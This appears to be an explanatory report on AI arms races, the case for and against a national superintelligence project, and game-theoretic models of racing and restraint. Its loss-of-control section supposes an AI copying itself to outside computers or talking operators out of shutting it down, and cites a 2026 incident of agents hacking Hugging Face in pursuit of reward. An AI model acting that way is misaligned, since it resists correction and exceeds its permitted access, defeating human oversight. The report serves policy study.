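# AI arms races and the case for and against a national superintelligence project

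## What an AI arms race is, and what a national project would be

An AI arms race is a competition in which companies or states speed up their work on artificial intelligence because a rival might reach their goal first, and sacrifice some safety or security to go faster. Two firms competing to build a better product are in an arms race only when one of them drops a safety test, or skimps on guarding its models against theft, because the other is close behind. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive field.

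One proposed answer is a national project, in which one government directs an effort to build AGI or superintelligence and the leading companies' talent and computing power are merged or placed under its control. Supporters expect it to end the rivalry between domestic companies and keep foreign actors from obtaining the technology. Critics expect it to frighten other states into going faster. No government has announced such a project, so both sides rely on indirect evidence: mathematical models, historical parallels, war games, and how companies and governments already behave.

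The debate began among academics. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a small mathematical model of teams that trade safety for speed, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the worry to a wider public a year later. Policymakers in Washington approached the subject as a matter of national security. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded in 2021 that AI requires government oversight, investment and control in security applications. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a series of essays that the US government would have to take charge of the effort to build superintelligence. Later that year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

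### Two races that feed each other

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and their competitors are racing for customers, researchers and capital, while the United States and China are racing for economic and military power. The two races have different stakes, but each drives the other because the countries compete mostly through their domestic companies.

Money is the most visible link between competition among companies and competition among countries. By one estimate, US investment in AI exceeds $700 billion in 2026. Companies spend it to beat their rivals, but every data centre they build also adds to a national capacity that foreign governments have to take into account. The companies can then cite a foreign government's response when they ask for electricity, permits and more capital. Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure by 2029, is a joint venture of OpenAI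 and several partners, but President Donald Trump took part in announcing it.

Armed forces buy AI from commercial firms. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to use machine learning to identify people and objects in drone video. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, found in 2021 that most suppliers of AI equipment to the Chinese military were private technology companies founded after 2010. A commercial advance can therefore reach the armed forces without anybody deciding to start a weapons programme.

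Politicians and company leaders also use foreign rivals to argue for policies at home. Trump opened his November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science, by placing the country in a race for global technology dominance, according to the text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. In a June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he attributed the American lead partly to a refusal of "overly burdensome regulation". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called for measures that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter limits on the most advanced AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears for human survival as a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed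 media treated Amodei's warnings as scaremongering to help America.

How far states are racing to build superintelligence is less certain than talk of a race suggests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to join such a race. It warns that the United States, believing a race is already under way, could provoke one.

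### What the rivals fear

That worry is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Suppose the United States moved its best models into guarded government data centres, purely to stop theft. Officials in Beijing could no longer tell what the models were for. They would have to plan for the worst and might speed up their own programme, and officials in Washington would then feel that the added security had been justified.

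The worst case either side could plan for is that the other gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. An AI that could locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher might provide one by letting its owner destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it. Rendall and colleagues report serious doubts about whether AI could give anyone such an advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence had devised them, and other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

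How much a lead in AI matters depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development. AI systems already do a good deal of the engineering at AI companies. If each generation of AI builds a better one in less time, a lead of a few months could become too large for the runner-up to close. Researchers call this process an intelligence explosion. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. Sceptics reply that even brilliant designs must still go through procurement and production before they have any practical effect. If the sceptics are right about the pace, the danger would remain anyway, because a government that merely believes its rival is about to pull far ahead has reason enough to act.

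Loss of control is a different fear, one that has little to do with a rival. It means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and nobody can correct them any longer. For example, a system built to run a laboratory's experiments could not run them if it were switched off. If it pursued that goal single-mindedly, it would have reason to copy itself to outside computers or talk its operators out of switching it off, even without any ill will towards them. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found that nobody could be very confident either that such behaviour poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. Rendall and colleagues have since cited investigations of a 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident fell well short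 of loss of control, since investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done, but it was the same kind of failure on a small scale.

### Why AI is not like missiles

A government is usually the only customer for the missiles it orders, so it gives up very little trade if it agrees to build fewer. Developers sell leading AI models to businesses and the public, and the income helps pay for the next ones. A model that helps a programmer find a flaw in software can also help an intelligence service exploit it. A state would therefore find it hard to leave the military race while staying in the commercial one.

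Missiles are also easier to count than AI capabilities are to measure. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the software inside, and the tests that developers use to measure what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. Rendall and colleagues conclude that two governments may therefore reach different views of the balance of power and go to war, each believing that it has a good chance of winning. If each instead believed it was behind, both would build faster. The difficulty of measuring AI capabilities also hampers verification, which is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. It is much less clear what inspectors should count under an AI treaty than under a missile treaty, where they can count launchers.

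A missile stays in its silo until someone launches it, but the winner of a race to superintelligence might lose control of its own system and fall victim to it, along with everyone else. Of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe, this loss of control is new, while being overtaken and stumbling into war are familiar from earlier arms races. A country that gets to superintelligence first by neglecting safety may be no better off than if it had lost.

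### How far a government can go

The atomic bomb was a government programme from the start, whereas private companies built today's AI. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* predicts that AI will follow the path of telecommunications, which companies built, governments then regulated, and security agencies eventually gained the right to access. It may, but a right to access a network gives a government much less power than control over what the network's owner builds next, and there are many levels of government involvement between the two.

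Regulation is the lightest form. President Joe Biden's 2023 order required companies that trained large models to share their safety-test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes it as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI (the most advanced models). Trump has since revoked it. A newer American scheme is voluntary. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency is to evaluate new models against a secret benchmark and decide which count as frontier models.

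Contracts let a government pay for the work it wants, as the Department of Energy does with its awards to research projects under the Genesis Mission. An equity stake makes the state a part-owner, entitled to a share of the profits and perhaps a vote. The US government took a stake of roughly a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Compulsory powers go further because the company cannot refuse. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, a US president can require a firm to fill government orders before those of other customers. A company subject to all of these would still usually choose which model to train next.

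*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a government might set up a merged national project: it could nationalise the developers, start its own independent project, or form a public-private partnership. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* adds that centralisation would not require literal nationalisation, though the result could be much the same in practice.

Not all of these count as a national project in the sense used here. That depends on who directs the leading developers' work and controls their computers. Nationalisation qualifies. A partnership qualifies if the government has the final say over what the companies build, but not if it only provides funding. A state laboratory that works alongside competing companies does not qualify, however large it is, because the race between the companies continues. Neither the Genesis Mission nor Stargate qualifies, although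 some people have compared Stargate with the Manhattan Project because of its size.

A joint international project is the same kind of effort, run by several states under shared rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines one version, a US-led partnership of governments and companies from allied countries.

### What "Super Intelligence" means in US documents

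A search of US government documents for signs of a superintelligence project will now turn up hundreds of false ones, because on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order uses the definition of AI already in federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, which includes ordinary spam filters. The order also requires Trump's science adviser to draft a new legal definition, so the meaning may change.

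The result is confusing even inside the government. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the State Department presents Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence but goes back to "AI" further down the same page. The talks that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September are the "SI Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. Members of Congress still use the word in its older sense. The ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed that month targets one type of AI (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Usually, "Super Intelligence" means AI in general and "superintelligence" means a system far beyond human ability.

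### Three tests for a proposal

Whether a national project would stabilize the competition depends on what "stable" means. Cold War nuclear strategists distinguished crisis stability, in which no state gains by attacking first, from arms-race stability, in which no state gains by building faster. Assessing competition in AI also requires measuring the safety margin, which is the time and resources a leading developer can spend on safety without losing its lead.

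Crisis stability would fail if a government concluded that it had to destroy or sabotage a rival's data centres now because next year would be too late. This would be a preventive attack, one made to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Rendall and colleagues find reasons to doubt that China or the United States would try it, since both have nuclear weapons and neither could be sure of eliminating the other's programme. But they think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

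A project can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose three American companies lead the field, each two months ahead of the next, and the best Chinese laboratory is eight months behind the leader. The leader can delay for two months to do safety work before a domestic competitor passes it. If the three companies merge, their nearest rival is the Chinese laboratory, so the margin grows to eight months. Now suppose the Chinese government believes the merger is a military programme and responds with a crash effort that cuts the gap to three months. The Americans still have one more month for safety work than before the merger, but arms-race stability is worse because both states are building faster. If the gap falls below two months, the Americans also have less time for safety work than before the merger.

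*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a similar conflict over secrecy. A national project may be the hardest kind of project to steal from, since a government can impose strict rules on staff, buildings and networks. But other states may also fear it more than they would fear any company, because they would expect its owner to use the results against them.

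## Models of developers trading safety for speed

A formal model makes it possible to weigh a merger's wider lead against the greater fear it causes among rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first such model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), though they started from the simpler question of why developers who understand the danger would still skimp on precautions. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and several later models extend it or drop one of its assumptions.

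### Capability minus safety

Each of n teams has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk, because no other team switches on an AI.

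The model puts capability and safety on the same scale, so a team whose capability is 0.3 higher than its rival's can also set its safety level 0.3 higher and still tie. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability usually decides the race, but when µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by taking fewer precautions.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore what the team loses if a rival succeeds safely, divided by what it loses in a disaster. It falls when the team comes to trust its rival or to believe that a disaster would be worse than it had thought.

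### How much safety a lead buys

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − D. It would then succeed with a probability just under s − D, and since success is worth 1 and disaster 0, that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It prefers to let the leader win as long as

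s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing, and safety cannot exceed 1, so it chooses s = min(1, D/e). Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team in a race with any number of teams, where D is its lead over the runner-up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a more general model.

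With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. To catch up, the laggard would have to cut its safety to 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3. It gets the same payoff (half of 0.6) by standing aside. If enmity rises to 1 while everyone's technology stays the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

Suppose a government merges the leader with the country's other developers and the lead over a foreign rival doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6. (This example is not from the paper.) If the rival's enmity stayed at 0.5, the leader could take complete precautions and the risk would drop from 40% to zero. But if the rival saw the merger as a bid for dominance and its enmity rose to 1, the leader's safety would be 0.6 and the risk would still be 40%. A merger makes this race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases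 enmity.

Only the laggard's enmity enters the derivation, because the leader is going to win and its own feelings about losing make no difference. For a national project, what matters is therefore how a foreign government perceives it, which the project's founders can influence but not decide. Nobody has measured a real lead or a real government's enmity on these scales, so the formula can be used to find the direction of a change's effect but not to make forecasts.

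### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows every team's. The first is plausible because, they point out, AI researchers know what staff and money they have but not how hard the problem is, so they are more or less ignorant of their own chances.

In that condition all teams choose the same safety. Suppose one of them reduces its safety by a small amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now slightly less safe. Gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so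 weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

With µ set at 2, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. At any level of either, it is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only when every team happens to be weak. If every team's capability is public, the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close, which happens much more often.

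There are exceptions. When µ and enmity are both 0.5, two teams run a 67% risk with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge. And when µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five under private knowledge lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because a weak and reckless team rarely beats four others. Still, Armstrong and colleagues judge that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to influence the number of teams. They also list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. That makes sense for the partners in a merger, but it leaves open how the merger would affect the enmity of teams outside it.

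Emery-Xu and colleagues overturn part of the result on information by adding luck to the model. The team with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much the score matters. With a score 0.1 above its rival's, a team wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 5 and more than 99% of the time at 50. Higher decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety then does more to improve a team's chance of winning. Ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge, but public knowledge is now safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high (above about 6 in their main simulation). Two teams that know they are closely matched and that luck will probably decide the winner have little to gain from neglecting safety, whereas a team that knows only its own weakness may still take the risk.

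Their practical advice depends on timing. They expect openness about capabilities to help early on, when nobody knows which approach will work and decisiveness is low, and to do harm near the end, when decisiveness is high. In 2023 they warned against hype about imminent human-level AI and cited experts who thought it was decades away. That estimate now looks too long, which by their own reasoning weakens the case for openness.

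### The laggard who gambles

In the original model, a bigger lead never makes anyone less safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that it can when states choose when to deploy a technology as well as how carefully. Waiting lets a state learn how to reduce the risks, but deploying early might win the race. A trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits unless it catches up. One that is both very hostile and fairly close behind will gamble on a version it does not yet understand, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. A national project that opened a modest lead over a hostile and capable rival could therefore be more dangerous than either a tie or a lead too large to challenge.

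There is some experimental support for this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development. The data showed no clear effect from the level of risk, which should matter a great deal if people calculate as the models assume. Volunteers in a laboratory game differ greatly from governments and company boards, but the result is a reason to trust the models more on the effect of position in the race than on the effect of risk.

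The same work by Stafford and colleagues finds that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. As a hypothetical example, suppose a state can deploy a modest system with a 5% risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 40% risk, and it chooses the modest one. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful system. If 20% is low enough for the state to switch, the risk it runs quadruples. This effect, which economists call risk compensation, can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technology. Once they are deploying it, safety work can no longer cause them to switch to it.

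### When regulation helps

Companies may copy whatever seems to work instead of solving for an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who imitate the more successful among them. Developing AI takes many rounds, and the winner gets a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones move faster, say 1.5 times as fast, but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains.

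When the prize is close, the payoffs can be scaled so that two safe developers sharing it each earn 1 per round. Two unsafe developers reach it sooner, so each earns 1.5 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that an unsafe developer loses its winnings. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 3 × (1 − p), while the safe one earns almost nothing. At p = 0.6, each developer earns 1 if both are safe and 0.6 if both are unsafe, but an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 1.2. Developers would therefore be better off if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads because they imitate whoever earns the most.

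This conflict exists only for a middle range of risks, between p = 0.33 and p = 0.78 at this speed. Above that range, unsafe developers fail so often that safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Below it, going fast is best for the group as well as the individual, so enforcing safety rules would reduce welfare. Adding more developers widens the range in which regulation helps, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one that cheats. If the prize is far off, safe behaviour mostly prevails without regulation, and regulators may even need to encourage risk-taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) builds on the same risk ranges and examines voluntary commitments as a way to avoid regulating where it would do harm.

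The low-risk result depends on whose welfare is counted. In the basic model, a setback ruins only the developer who caused it. Han and colleagues find the same zones in a short race when all the participants share the damage, but their measure of welfare still covers only the participants. Loss of control would also hurt people outside the race, and counting them would shrink the zone in which recklessness is best for everyone.

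### Races without a finish line

In all these models, the race ends when somebody wins, and it is far from clear that a real race would. An essay on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that military AI has no fixed endpoint and that rivals quickly copy or reverse-engineer whatever a leader achieves. In the formula, leaks shrink D, and with it the level of safety that the leader can maintain. The loser may also carry on after losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, in races where the loser tests dangerous technology too, both sides become less careful the more the loser's precautions matter, because each bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness.

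*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm has advanced beyond what safety knowledge can handle, and the larger that gap, the more likely the disaster.

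Firms that slow to the pace of safety research give up some profit growth. If racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half their top speed, keeping pace with it would raise profits by 5% a year. Two evenly matched firms would then prefer to hold back together once racing carried a risk equivalent to more than about 5% a year, but they might still race. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. In a middle range, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high, only restraint is stable. Faster safety research favours restraint, but a race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the developers can.

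Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. If a firm can keep its internal systems secret until release, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more by cheating. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to each other. Secrecy therefore looks protective when teams make a single choice, but harmful in a long rivalry where each side watches the other. If the competition is a long rivalry, this counts against a closely guarded national project, since rivals would see less of its progress.

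### How much of the danger comes from competition

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of the problem with a model of three laboratories that divide their computing power between customers, safety and research on new capabilities. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe during that period is 75%. Under a common rule that limits research at every laboratory, the same progress takes 69 months and the probability falls to about 4%.

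The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until the laboratories would choose to race that fast. The model therefore offers no evidence that a real race would be that fast or that deadly. It is more informative about why laboratories rush. They want to beat each other to the prize, and each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if the starting probability is 25% instead of 75%. The contest's share is smaller if the laboratories first start counting all the harm they do. Averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, its share is 65% with a starting probability of 75%, and 44% with 25%.

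Merging all three laboratories would end the race between them, but a foreign laboratory close behind would start another. One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its discoveries at once, because none could then get ahead. This is consistent with the finding that public knowledge raises risk, since knowing that a rival is close encourages a laboratory to cut corners, while having the rival's discoveries removes the reason to race. As Gan notes, real releases come late and incomplete. They also reach foreign competitors.

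*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that fragmentation is harmful. In its model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Past a critical market size, firms race towards AGI even though reaching it has negative expected value for them. In some settings, outcomes improve if firms consolidate or if a government joins the race with a cautious project of its own. Such a project would not meet this report's definition of a national project.

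### When safety sells, and who pays when it fails

For many products, precautions are a selling point as well as a cost, though every model so far treats them only as a cost. A company whose software leaks its clients' files, for example, will lose clients. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider and the competing firms that benefit from its safety work, and finds that competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximize the industry's profits. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms rush when moving first brings an advantage, but may delay deployment when they can learn from a rival's mistakes.

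Customers pay for protection from faults that would hurt them, but are much less willing to pay to protect strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies have too little reason to prevent them. Loss of control is one such harm. Companies competing for customers may therefore make reliable products and still neglect the precautions that matter most in a race to superintelligence.

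A government has more reason than a company to count harm to its own citizens, which is an argument for putting a government in charge. But governments differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies would care more than autocracies. In their model, a state takes fewer precautions when competing with a less cautious rival than with an equally cautious one, because the less cautious rival could get ahead by cutting corners.

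## Models of states choosing to race or to pause

In the models of developers, a race is already under way and each competitor chooses how careful to be. Governments can also choose whether to race at all. Advocates of racing usually describe this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Critics describe it as a trust dilemma, in which each side does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. Game theorists also call the trust dilemma a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

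Both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma can end in a race, so observers can't tell which one two states are in just from seeing them race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would gain by breaking an agreement even if it were certain that the other would keep it, so the agreement must be enforced with penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable. In a trust dilemma, neither state wants to cheat unless it expects the other to, so each mainly needs assurance that the other will comply. Verification can provide some of that assurance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a remedy of this second kind, based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

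Launching a national project could persuade a rival to start racing if the two states are in a trust dilemma, but not if the rival would race whatever happens.

### A worked example

In a simple model, two equally capable states each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or pause for safety work. Each values a safe win at 1 and a loss at 0. If both pause, each still has an even chance of building superintelligence first, and safely, so a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each. A state that races always beats one that pauses, but if either or both race, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe worth −C to each. Racing against a state that pauses is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.15C. These numbers are simplified and illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

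| What the two states do | Value to the first state | If C = 1 | If C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.325 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.75 |

If the rival races, racing is always better, because the state risks catastrophe either way and only racing gives it a chance of winning. If the rival pauses, racing is better only if 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which requires C to be below about 2.3. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below that figure and a trust dilemma when C is above it.

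At C = 1, a state gains 0.2 by racing against a pauser, so a treaty would need a penalty of more than 0.2 to deter it. At C = 5, it would lose 0.4 by racing against a pauser, so no penalty is necessary, but it would still race if it thought the other state probably would. Comparing expected values shows that it should pause if it is at least 52% sure that its rival will. This threshold falls as the catastrophe gets worse, from 81% at C = 3 to 27% at C = 10.

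### When one state is ahead

The example is the simplest case of the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Its four variables include the capability gap, which is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic size. Another is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a state misses out on if its rival wins safely. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0.7 it still gets 0.3. A third, C, is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, which falls on both states and can be larger than the value of winning.

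The fourth variable is technological uncertainty, which Roussel and colleagues describe as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and which state is better able to build it. But in their formula one state always wins, so the variable in effect sets how far luck can outweigh capability. It is roughly the opposite of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

As in the safety-for-speed model, precautions slow a state down. A state that pauses takes complete precautions, while one that races gains 0.15 in speed but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues took the 15% from surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain.

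Four situations can result. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", they may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other. In "Safe Harmony", both pause without needing any assurance. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. The model's formulas give these ranges of C for each:

| The two states | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
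| Equal, uncertainty 0.1, loser gets nothing | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Equal, uncertainty 0.2, loser gets nothing | below 0.8 | never | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Equal, uncertainty 0.1, loser gets 0.3 | below 0.8 | never | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| One leads by 0.2, uncertainty 0.1, loser gets nothing | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

In the worked example, Safe Harmony is impossible because a pauser always loses to a racer. If luck affects the outcome, a pauser sometimes wins, and the world then gets the safe system instead of the risky one. If C is high enough, a state would rather pause and take that chance than race. Greater uncertainty and a smaller winner's advantage both make a pause easier to reach.

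Subversion can happen only when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and C is 2. Racing would give the laggard only 0.15 in extra speed, so a leader that pauses still wins 62% of the time. The leader therefore does better by pausing, which is worth 0.51 to it, than by racing, which is worth 0.45. The laggard would have little chance of winning if it paused too, so it does better by racing (0.21) than by pausing (0.12). The risk of catastrophe is about 6%, because the laggard wins 38% of the time and 15% of those wins end in catastrophe.

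A national project that merged a country's leading developers might create a lead of that size. At C = 2, two equal states are in the Trust situation, where they run a 15% risk if both race and none if both pause. A lead of 0.2 would move them to Subversion, where the 6% risk is lower than in a mutual race but higher than in a pause that holds. At C = 5, the same lead would move them from Trust to Safe Harmony. In this model, a merger therefore helps most when both governments greatly fear a catastrophe. The calculation leaves out any change in how much the rival fears defeat, and it assumes that the loser stops work once the other state has won.

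### Restraint over many rounds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, models both a single decision and a long series of them. Two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country imposes an expected loss of c on both.

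Accelerating while the other country stays at the baseline raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, with the same structure as a trust dilemma, if c is larger. For example, suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and the slower country has a 20% chance of being first. Acceleration then gains a country 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Both countries will accelerate if they put the shared cost at 1, but they could agree to hold back if they put it at 3.

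In the longer version, the countries invest over many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does each country earns a return on its ordinary AI. If the slower pace earns more than acceleration before AGI arrives, countries can maintain restraint even when the final prize alone would produce a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 1, acceleration brings a net gain of 1.4 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the slower pace has to earn only about 0.16 more per round to outweigh that gain. At a 50% chance, it has to earn 1.4 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer.

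Going slower probably would not earn a country more than accelerating, since companies that release better models sooner can win customers from their rivals. Abraham and colleagues also consider a threat that if either country accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. When AGI is far enough off, this threat deters acceleration as long as two slow countries earn more in the meantime than two fast ones. That condition is more plausible, because two fast countries may both spend heavily without either gaining an advantage. But the threat depends on verification, because a country can punish cheating only if it can detect it.

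Repeated play looks less promising in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). The paper starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Repetition made the competition worse in these models, as did the prospect of new "wonder weapons" and of preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation could appear only after Root added existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

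Abraham and colleagues assume that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The same assumption is built into the worked example for the danger of catastrophe. Joining a race therefore adds no danger in either model, which may make joining look better than it is. If two countries accelerating were much more dangerous than one, a state might prefer to let its rival accelerate alone.

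### The case that racing defeats itself

A month after the commission on China recommended its Manhattan-style programme, Katzke and Futerman (2024) tried in *The Manhattan Trap* to refute the argument for racing using two of its advocates' own premises. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments are rational, understand what is at stake, and care most about their own survival.

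If both premises hold, a rival has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that. The rival might not have realised what superintelligence would mean, but then there is no one to race against. The project might stay secret, but its data centres, energy use and staff would be hard to hide. The rival might expect to win, but then the race is too close for either side to spare time for safety.

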